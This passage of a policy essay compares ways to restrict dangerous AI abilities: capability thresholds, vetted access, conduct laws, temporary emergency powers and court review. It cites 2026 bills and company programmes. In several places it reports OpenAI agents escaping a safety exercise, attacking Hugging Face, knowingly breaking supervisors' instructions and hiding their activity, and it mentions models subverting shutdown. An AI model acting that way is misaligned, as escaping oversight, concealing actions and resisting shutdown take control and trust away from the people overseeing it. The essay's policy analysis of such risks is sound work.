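Vague thresholds make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has applied its own rule correctly. The US government's classified hacking benchmark is even harder to check. Vagueness also makes a boundary easier to widen after an incident, because officials or executives can reinterpret the threshold without openly changing it.

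Companies' thresholds are also becoming tied to law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit California's AI transparency law and the EU's code of practice. It defines hacking risk to include both making attacks easier for more people and making them more damaging. A company that uses a threshold to show that it complies with the law may find it harder to weaken that threshold quietly. Regulators who want a wider control would also have less to build from scratch.

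Capability boundaries still fit the reason for having them better than any rule based on data, compute or field, and they are more likely to keep covering the hazard when developers find new ways to build models.

### Precursor abilities in the Sanders and Casar bill

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as either a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, the ban would be permanent, while a separate pause on advanced AI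 development would last until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

The pause in Sanders and Casar's bill is not a targeted control, but the bill's treatment of precursors is harder to classify. Precursors are dangerous abilities that a model could have well before it was superintelligent, such as subverting shutdown commands and conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. According to the bill's summary, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of these abilities. But in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, Sanders' office described the bill as outlawing systems that have them. A developer could comply with a removal requirement by retraining a model, but might have to give the model up under a ban. Sanders and Casar had not released the full text when they announced the bill, and it was unclear how much support the bill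 had, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

Either version would probably affect general-purpose models that companies already sell. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in every run. Sanders' announcement also cited the attack on Hugging Face. Axios reports that in that attack, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and tried to hide what they were doing.

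Removing hacking ability would hurt defenders, who need the same skills as attackers. "Unauthorised" describes only the circumstances of an attack. The agency could require models to refuse to attack without permission, but that rule would govern their behaviour and leave their abilities in place. Shutdown is an easier case, because hardly anyone needs a model that resists its operator's attempts to switch it off.

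If the bill is meant to keep humans in control of AI, that is a direct reason to cover models that can subvert a shutdown, but only a partial reason to cover models that can hack. An AI system that escaped its operators would probably need to break into other computers, but a model that only helps human criminals poses a different danger. The summary also refers to dangerous capabilities "like" these two. If the bill has similar wording, the agency could add other capabilities without going back to Congress, whereas a closed list would be harder to widen.

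### Who may use it

An access boundary lets approved people use a model's full abilities, while others get a restricted version or nothing. Anthropic did this for security work when it gave Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners and Fable 5 to the public.

OpenAI has two similar programmes for biology. GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research, is available only to approved organisations. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports that it beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on six of 11 tasks in a research benchmark. It improved most at designing the DNA and reagents for cloning, a task on which language models often misled novices in the eight-week trial. In another test, which involved predicting what unpublished RNA sequences do, the best of the model's ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts. The restriction therefore covers abilities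 that ordinary models have lacked.

To qualify for GPT-Rosalind, an organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure environment. At first OpenAI accepted only business customers in the United States. Since 11 September, eligible organisations anywhere have been able to apply.

The other programme gives organisations fuller use of OpenAI's ordinary models for biology. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity and affiliation, and to describe research that fits their institution's mission. The terms also cover background checks where appropriate, a named person to oversee use of the programme, and a duty to report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours.

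Vetting can also support resilience by letting OpenAI give defenders a model that it otherwise restricts. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) describes a programme that has sponsored access for vetted developers of pandemic-preparedness tools since May. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* lists uses that include monitoring for outbreaks and developing medical countermeasures.

Programmes that vet users work only while the company runs the model itself, because a person with a copy of the weights doesn't need an account. A single leak of GPT-Rosalind's weights would defeat the vetting. Access boundaries therefore limit the hazard only until an open-weight model gains the same ability, which reportedly took about five months for hacking.

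#### People without an institution

Vetting leaves out many people with good reasons to use a model. A retired virologist or an amateur biologist at a community laboratory has no institution to vouch for them. A small start-up may have no one to monitor its staff. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that identity checks raise privacy concerns and may exclude legitimate anonymous users, and that attackers can pass the checks with stolen identities.

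Affiliation is also an imperfect guide to intentions. Aum Shinrikyo's lead biologist had done graduate work in virology, which would have strengthened an application for access.

Screening errors fall mostly on harmless people because there are far more of them. Suppose 100,000 people apply for access and ten mean harm. If the checks catch nine of the ten and wrongly reject 5 per cent of everyone else, one attacker gets in and about 5,000 legitimate researchers are left out. Excluding those researchers may be justified if an attacker could use the model to start a pandemic, but not if attackers could easily get the same help elsewhere.

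Outsiders also can do little to check who gets access and why. OpenAI can suspend an organisation at its "sole discretion" and can change the terms of its biology programme by posting new ones on its website. The restriction would be easy to widen. A company that already has identity checks and review staff for biology could use them for chemistry too, much as Volokh's town could add face recognition once it had bought the cameras. So far, though, OpenAI has made GPT-Rosalind available to more organisations.

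### What a person does with it

A conduct boundary prohibits certain acts but lets anyone have the model. The US law on bomb-making instructions shows how narrow such a rule can become.

Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted instructions for building a similar bomb on the internet. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute such information for criminal purposes. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, say her first draft covered any bomb-making information online, but it appears to have been narrower. According to the Congressional Record (1995), an early version applied to people who intended or knew that someone would use the information for a crime, and to those who "reasonably should know". Even so, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union said the original version would have made newspapers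 liable for describing the Oklahoma bomb, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Senate passes bill restricting speech on bomb-making* (1995).

Feinstein dropped "reasonably should know" before introducing the proposal on 5 June. In that day's debate she also agreed to remove "likely", so knowing that someone would probably use the information for a crime was no longer enough.

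Senator Orrin Hatch wanted Feinstein to go further and punish only intent, because explosives companies teach people to make explosives for mining and other lawful work. Senator Joe Biden answered with the example of a shopkeeper who sells a bomb manual to a customer who has just announced a plan to kill a police officer. The shopkeeper may not want the officer to die, but knows what the customer means to do. Feinstein kept both knowledge and intent as grounds for punishment.

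The Senate accepted the proposal, but negotiators from the House and Senate replaced it with a study. The Department of Justice (1997) then found at least 50 publications in the Library of Congress that were largely about making bombs and other weapons. Because the information was already public, the department thought a general ban on publishing it would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. But the government can punish speech that forms part of a crime, such as telling a bank robber the combination to the safe. The department therefore recommended a law against sharing such information with the intent to help a crime, or while knowing that a particular recipient plans one.

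Congress passed a version of Feinstein's proposal in 1999, after negotiators removed it from three earlier bills. As the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains, the intended crime must be a federal crime of violence, whereas Feinstein's proposal covered any federal offence. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The law also covers weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones, so it already applies to someone who knowingly teaches a would-be attacker how to use a pathogen as a weapon, whether the teacher learned it from a book or a chatbot.

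The proposal began weeks after a bombing and became narrower over the next four years. This is good evidence that a conduct boundary can stay narrow after an incident, although much of the reason was the First Amendment, which may not protect model weights. In 1972 an appeals court had similarly narrowed an older law against teaching people to make explosives for riots. It upheld the law but read it as requiring intent or knowledge, even though the text also covered people with "reason to know".

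#### An equivalent law for AI

A similar law for AI could cover a person who uses a model to prepare an attack, and anyone who fine-tunes a model for a customer they know is planning one. It would not cover a developer who publishes weights knowing only that some of a million unknown users will be criminals. Kapoor and Narayanan should find this attractive, since they object to controls that burden toolmakers because of other people's crimes.

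A developer who advertised a model as a way to make pathogens would face more legal risk. In 1997 an appeals court held that the First Amendment did not protect the publisher of a manual for contract killers. For the purposes of the case, the publisher had accepted that it intended to help criminals.

The bomb-making law is harder to apply to companies that host models. It covers companies as well as individuals, but if a classifier flags a conversation that no employee reads, it is unclear whether the company knows what the user is planning. If a flag counted as knowledge, some companies would report dangerous users sooner, but others might stop looking for them.

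Intent is also hard to prove, as sceptics of the bomb-making bill pointed out in the Los Angeles Times article *Bill Takes Aim at Bomb Instructions on Net*. But courts regularly judge intent, in public and with a right of appeal, so outsiders can check this boundary more easily than a company's decision about a threshold.

A conduct rule covers new tools without amendment, as long as a person is responsible for the harm. But it has a gap when an AI agent acts on its own. OpenAI's agents told one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions when they attacked Hugging Face, so a law that required intent by someone at the company would probably not have applied.

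#### Why punishment may come too late

Punishment deters people who expect to be caught and fear prison. Someone planning a mass killing may expect to die in it, or may believe that nobody could trace an outbreak to its source. Murder already carries the heaviest sentences, so another 20 years for misusing a model would add little deterrence. If the attack started a pandemic, a conviction would not undo the harm.

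Conduct laws can still work before an attack, because police can arrest people for preparing one. The Department of Justice describes a Minnesota group that learned to make ricin, a deadly poison, from a mail-order pamphlet. The FBI arrested its members while they were still considering whom to attack.

Luck played a larger part in another case. In 1993 Thomas Lavy tried to enter Canada with 130 grams of ricin, enough to kill more than 32,000 people if given in individual doses. Canadian officials sent him back to the United States because of the amount of cash he was carrying. The threat of punishment had not stopped him from getting the poison, and he killed himself before he could stand trial.

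Open-weight models could make such plots harder to detect. Buying a pamphlet or consulting an expert leaves a trace or a witness, but someone who asks a model on their own computer may leave neither until they start buying materials.

### An open-weight model that someone trains further

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a general-purpose model that falls just short of a biological threshold. A university team trains it further on virology data to help design vaccines, and the new version crosses the threshold. The team publishes that version too, and an attacker downloads it.

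A capability rule based only on the model as released would not have applied to the original developer. It would apply to the university team, but the team has no specialists to test for dangerous abilities, so it might not know that its version had crossed the threshold. The extra training would probably also fall far short of the European Commission's rough test for a significant modification, which is a third of the original compute.

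The rule could instead cover any model that people could easily train to cross the threshold. Sanders and Casar's wording on superintelligence similarly covers systems that "can easily be modified" to reach it. Under this rule, a developer would have to train its own model as an attacker might before publishing it. Teaching the model to refuse, or trying to remove hazardous knowledge after training, would not be enough, because fine-tuning can undo both, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

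"Easily" would need a definition, such as a spending limit. Suppose the rule covers any model that someone could push over the threshold for $20,000 or less. A developer could then publish a model that costs $100,000 to push over the threshold. If that cost halves every year, it will fall below $20,000 in less than two and a half years, and nobody will be able to recall the published weights.

An access rule would not let the original developer control the team or the attacker. The team could have kept its version on a university server and vetted each user, but it lost that option when it published the weights. Restricting the virology data might have stopped the team earlier, but only if the data was not already public.

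Under a conduct rule, only the attacker broke the law, because neither the developer nor the team intended harm or knew of a particular person who did. The police would have to discover the plot in time to stop it.

| Type of rule | Original developer | University team | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability as released | May publish | Covered, but may not know it | Can download the new version |
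| Capability after easy modification | Must test modified versions first, and may have to withhold the weights | Has no weights to train if the developer withholds them | Has nothing to download if the developer withholds them |
| Access | Loses control on release | Could vet users only by hosting the model | Needs no approval |
| Conduct | Lawful | Lawful | Commits a crime |

Of these rules, only the one about easy modification could have stopped the original release, and which models it covers depends almost entirely on the spending limit. A $20,000 limit would have excluded this model, while a $1 million limit would have covered it and perhaps most other capable open-weight models, including many that nobody would ever have trained on virology. Advocates of openness would reasonably see the higher limit as, in effect, a ban on open weights, while advocates of nonproliferation could answer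 that any lower limit would miss the case they fear.

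## Controls designed to be temporary or hard to extend

A control that will soon be out of date can still be useful if it only has to last until society has better defences.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time lag between the most advanced models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

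Toner argues that training the most advanced model keeps getting more expensive, while matching a level of performance already reached quickly gets cheaper. A policy aimed at whoever is most advanced can therefore concentrate on a few huge computing clusters, but one aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, has to cover more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

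She thinks many supporters of open models end their argument here, although showing that a permanent ban would fail does nothing to prevent the attacks. She proposes using the buffer to strengthen defences. A restriction is then, by design, a way station to resilience.

Much of the work would have to be finished before the restriction ends. For hacking, Toner suggests helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security, building the best models' abilities into widely used defensive software, and planning how to recover from large attacks. For biology, her list includes screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, detecting outbreaks earlier, and developing drugs that work against many viruses. She says she is no expert in either field and offers these ideas as a sketch.

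There are two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers or governments can use a targeted control to delay the wide availability of a dangerous ability, and researchers can forecast the ability earlier so that defenders start sooner.

Toner does not promise that this will be enough, because several threats could arrive at once, or a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse by people and is less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

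### A restriction that starts at month 0

Suppose a company restricts a model with a new hacking ability, and eight months later another developer publishes an open-weight model with the same ability. Defenders start work when the restriction begins. Some defences take six months to install and others take 18.

| | Six-month defence | 18-month defence |
|---|---|---|
| Defence ready | Month 6 | Month 18 |
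| Time exposed without the restriction | 6 months | 18 months |
| Time exposed with it | None | 10 months |
| Restriction stops helping | Month 6 | Month 8 |

If only the six-month defence is needed, the restriction has served its purpose by month 6 and the company can release the model. If the slower defence is needed, the restriction stops helping at month 8, before the work is finished, though it has still cut the period of exposure by eight months. Keeping it longer denies attackers very little, because they can use the open-weight model, and may deny some defenders a better tool.

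Pressure to extend the restriction is strongest around month 8 in the slow case, when attackers are about to gain the ability and the defences are less than half finished. But extending the restriction on the closed model would hardly help, because attackers will get the ability from the open-weight release. Officials who want to protect hospitals for the remaining ten months will want to stop that release, so they will ask for a wider control as well as more time. An attack in month 10 would strengthen that demand, but by then it would be too late to recall the weights.

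If defenders acted on a forecast made ten months before month 0, they could close the gap without any wider control. If they started work on the six-month defence at month 3, they would finish at month 9, and the restriction would no longer cover the whole period.

The example also assumes a single dangerous ability. If a new one appeared every eight months and each restriction lasted six months, developers would be under some restriction three quarters of the time, even if every restriction ended on schedule.

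### Two bills on emergency powers

On 23 July 2026, members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Each would let a cabinet secretary restrict an AI model in an emergency, but they limit that power very differently.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues orders | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary |
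| Trigger | Imminent risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | A listed incident, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown, has already happened |
| When orders end | After 45 days if provisional or 90 if final; final orders are renewable | No expiry date |
| Models covered | General-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | AI systems whose training compute would cost over $100 million |
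| Changing that scope | Officials can only raise the threshold | Officials update the definitions every year |

The Kill Switch Act's power would be little use for creating a buffer, because officials could use it only after an incident. It is also unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face would have counted as one. The bill excludes incidents during "structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they attacked a real company.

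That attack added to the pressure for both bills. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, warned that the attack could be the first in a series of escalating accidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing models and hoped for a committee session on the bill in September, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representative Ted Lieu cites further hacks by closed models as a reason to pass the bill quickly in his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

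Neither bill has become law. As of September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action since the day the bill was introduced and referred to two House committees. Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 dies and has to be reintroduced. Londono (2026) notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that AI legislation in the next Congress could also face a veto from a president who favours light regulation.

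### Expiry dates

A power with an expiry date ends unless somebody renews it, so delay and disagreement favour the people who want it to end. Past cases suggest that expiry dates work only if renewal is difficult.

Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law in November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Parliament set the Act to expire after six months, but kept renewing or re-enacting the powers until it passed a permanent replacement in 2000.

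The US Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two still had expiry dates, and in 2015 an approaching deadline helped reformers pass a law that ended the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which Edward Snowden had revealed two years earlier. The temporary powers lapsed in 2020 because Congress and the president could not agree on a renewal.

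The federal ban on assault weapons expired on schedule in 2004, after ten years. Gun owners had a strong lobby, and the ban's supporters did not have the votes to renew it. Open-weight developers might also have enough support to prevent a temporary control from being renewed, as the July letter in their defence suggests.

Officials can sometimes avoid an expiry date by using another power. When the main US export control law lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the controls in force under emergency powers until Congress passed a new law in 2018. Each declared emergency also expired after a year unless the president renewed it, and presidents routinely did.

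The FRONTIER Act similarly lets the official who issued an order renew it, with no limit on the number of renewals. A provisional order, a final order and two renewals would last 315 days, enough to cover the eight months in the example. Covering all 18 months would take five renewals. But for each renewal, the Commerce Secretary would have to make a new written finding based on current facts and publish it with any necessary redactions. The Secretary would also have to lift an order early if the danger had passed. These conditions are stricter than those on presidential emergencies, though much weaker than requiring a vote in Congress.

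The Center for American Progress wants any federal power to restrict models to be temporary, and suggests letting Congress override its use. An override can be difficult because the president can veto it. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to overturn the veto. If an order instead expired unless Congress approved it, the administration would have to win the votes to keep it in place.

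Expiry dates can also end useful measures. A 2015 law protects companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats, and it lapsed for several weeks in late 2025. Roll Call (2026) reported in June that a long-term renewal had stalled partly because of political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency. In an adaptation buffer, the expiry date should therefore apply only to the restriction and not to the defensive programmes.

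Even the bills' expiry clauses are easy to drop. Roll Call described a draft in June that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act sets no end date for its override of state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the Act's targets.

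### Scope fixed by statute

Congress can write a control's scope into law so that only another law can widen it. The British limit on embryo research held because it was set this way. A US law on telephone calls shows what can happen when technology changes faster than the law.

In 1991 Congress restricted calls to mobile phones from automatic diallers, which it defined as equipment using "a random or sequential number generator". Marketers later switched to software that called people from stored lists. The Federal Communications Commission tried to cover these systems too, but in 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously held that a device had to use such a generator to count as an automatic dialler. After 30 years the definition was no wider, and much of the equipment used to make unwanted calls fell outside it.

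The FRONTIER Act carries the same risk. Officials could raise its compute threshold to exclude harmless models, but could not lower it as dangerous abilities came to need less compute. The bill would exclude Evo 2 and other specialised biological models from the start, both because they are too small and because it covers only models designed for general use.

An earlier bill would have allowed more flexibility. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal with the same threshold. The Energy Secretary could suggest a new definition in response to new evidence, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. The Kill Switch Act leaves much more to officials, who could change each year which companies and models it covers.

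### Published criteria and outside assessors

Published criteria let people check whether officials have a reason to add an item to a control list or remove one. The US list of dangerous pathogens is a good precedent. A 2002 law requires the health department to consider factors such as how contagious an agent is and whether treatments exist, and to review the list at least every two years. In 2012 the department added the SARS virus and removed several agents, including the fungi that cause valley fever. In 2021 it added laboratory-made hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. Outsiders could compare each change with the criteria.

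Nobody outside the process can do this with the government's August framework for AI models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that even companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model for review. Trahan told the magazine that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

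The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes two changes to the system under Executive Order 14409. The director of the National Security Agency now both sets the hacking standard and decides which models meet it, so no independent assessor can catch a mistake. One change would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for government use.

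The federation also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to a model. Criteria based on what an organisation does would let a water utility check whether it qualifies, and would make it harder for officials to favour their friends.

Both changes could work while the hacking benchmark stayed classified. But the research centres rely on government contracts, so they are better placed to correct a technical error than to resist political pressure.

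### Court review

Court review helps only if judges can act before a restriction has done its damage. In August 2020 President Trump ordered a ban on transactions with the Chinese messaging app WeChat. Users sued, and on 20 September a federal judge blocked the ban hours before it was due to take effect. She found that it raised serious questions under the First Amendment.

Companies are less able to challenge restrictions in court under export law. The 2018 statute exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary rules on court review, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. This makes export controls attractive to officials who want to restrict a model quickly.

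The FRONTIER Act would give developers more protection, but not immediately. A developer could request a hearing from the Commerce Department within ten days of a provisional order, and the department would have to decide within 30 days of the request. Except for constitutional claims, courts could not review the order until it became final. The June directive against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of the same length would have ended before a non-constitutional challenge could begin.

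Even so, the bill would have required officials in June to describe the danger, tell Congress within three days and set out the conditions for lifting the order. They would also have had to make a preliminary determination that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which would have been difficult if the vulnerabilities were as minor as Anthropic said.

The bill is meant to keep officials from using another power instead, so it would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a covered model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But officials could claim a different reason, such as dependence on a risky supplier, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

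Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Homeland Security Secretary to reconsider an order. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and no expiry date for the order.

### Exemptions for open weights

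An explicit exemption would protect open-weight developers even if the rest of a control expanded. The closest American precedent is a 1988 law that barred presidents from using their emergency economic powers to block trade in "informational materials", such as books and films. The Treasury read this narrowly, so in 1994 Congress extended the protection to works in any format. In 2020 two federal courts relied on the exemption when they blocked parts of President Trump's ban on TikTok.

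The exemption had blocked the executive branch but could not bind Congress, which passed a separate law in 2024 requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025.

Other exemptions don't cover the most dangerous models. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. Those duties began only in August 2025, so it is too early to tell whether the exemption will last.

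The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has no exception for open weights. The Act's definition of deployment includes letting other people copy and modify a model, and an emergency order would normally cover fine-tuned versions too. The order would bind the developer and anyone knowingly working with the developer, but not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights. The Center for American Progress also assumes that officials may sometimes restrict open-weight models, since it wants its safeguards to apply when they do.

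The Kill Switch Act as written would not cover a company that only published weights. It covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar and earn at least $500 million a year from it. But when officials update the definitions, they must consider how developers release weights, so they could close this gap without a new law.

An exemption also sets an end point for a temporary control. Once an open-weight model has the restricted ability, there is little reason to keep a closed model with the same ability from the public. The FRONTIER Act is unclear about whether a restriction would end then. It covers weapons assistance "that is not publicly available", which suggests that the restriction in the example should end at month 8. But it excludes public information only if people can get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so officials could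 argue that the restriction still applies after an open-weight equivalent is released.

### What each camp would still object to

Advocates of openness can argue that temporary powers tend to become permanent, and the British terrorism law supports their argument. An expiry date gives opponents another chance to end a security power, but legislators who let the power lapse risk being blamed for the next attack, while those who renew it rarely face consequences.

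Advocates of nonproliferation have the opposite worry, that a fixed scope will block a needed response. If a small open-weight model turned out to help novices make a pandemic virus, the Commerce Secretary could not use the FRONTIER Act against it. Officials might turn to export law instead, because the bill limits other powers only for models above the threshold. The smaller model's developer could then face a restriction with no 45-day limit and no right to a hearing.

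The US has tried to satisfy both camps in its drug law. Officials used to ban versions of the opioid fentanyl one at a time, and chemists kept altering the molecule to make versions that were not yet banned. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used a temporary power to ban the whole class for two years. The ban covered the altered versions, but critics objected that it also covered harmless compounds and perhaps some useful ones. Congress extended the ban repeatedly, often for only a few months, and made it permanent in July 2025.
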